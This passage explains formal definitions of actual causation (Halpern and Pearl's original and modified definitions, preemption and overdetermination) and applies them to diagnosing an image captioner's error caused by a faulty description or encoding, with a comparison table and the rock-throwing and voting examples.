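1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a setting of other variables, possibly different from their actual values, in which the outcome depends on the fact. As long as the fact remains, this setting must not itself prevent the outcome.
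3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match is a cause of the fire, but dropping a match and sneezing is not.

In the caption example, with E set to 0, the motorcycle appears if the description is faulty and disappears if it is correct, so the description is a cause. The same reasoning with D set to 0 shows that the encoding is also a cause. In practice, this means repairing one input and keeping it repaired while testing the other.

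Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the second condition. One may hold other variables only at the values they actually had, so one may no longer set E to 0 while testing D. The definitions then give different verdicts:

| Test or definition | Either fault is enough | The error needs both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Repair one input at a time | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
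| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | Only the two together are a cause | Each is a cause |

The modified definition is more useful to someone who wants to fix the caption, because it distinguishes errors that require two repairs from errors that require one. The right-hand column also shows a problem with requiring the error to persist when other inputs change. When an error occurs only if both inputs are faulty, changing the other input also removes it, so the named input fails this requirement even though it is a cause.

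The opposite test starts from correct inputs and introduces one fault at a time. Each fault will produce the motorcycle on its own if either is enough, and neither will if the error needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for circuits. Disrupting parts of a working model finds all the parts that are needed together but misses some that can replace one another. Restoring parts of a disrupted model finds all the parts that can replace one another but misses some that are needed together. A thorough diagnosis therefore needs both kinds of test.

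These theories are of limited use for diagnosing a captioner's errors, because they define what counts as a cause only once one knows the equations, such as M = max(D, E), and the diagnosis is an attempt to find the captioner's equation.

Testing every combination may still not show what caused the error. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. The captioner may work in the same way, taking the word "motorcycle" from the description and using the encoding only if no description mentions a motorcycle. The encoding would then have played no part in the original caption, but the four repairs would give the same results as if it had. The same problem arises when a model could take an answer from either a document or its memory.

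Halpern and Pearl handle the bottle example by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. The equivalent for a captioner is to look inside the model to find which input supplied the word. What counts as a cause can depend on which variables are included, and Halpern and Pearl openly accept this because people can then argue about which description of the situation is better. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects that their theory does not always distinguish preemption from overdetermination correctly.

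The earlier definitions can also count too many things as causes. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Halpern describes how B's two voters count as causes of A's victory under these definitions. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have led C by 9 votes to 8, and one of B's voters could have produced a tie by also switching to C. Similarly, imagining enough changes to the other inputs can make a harmless input count as a cause of an error, so a diagnosis that relies on such changes should list them.
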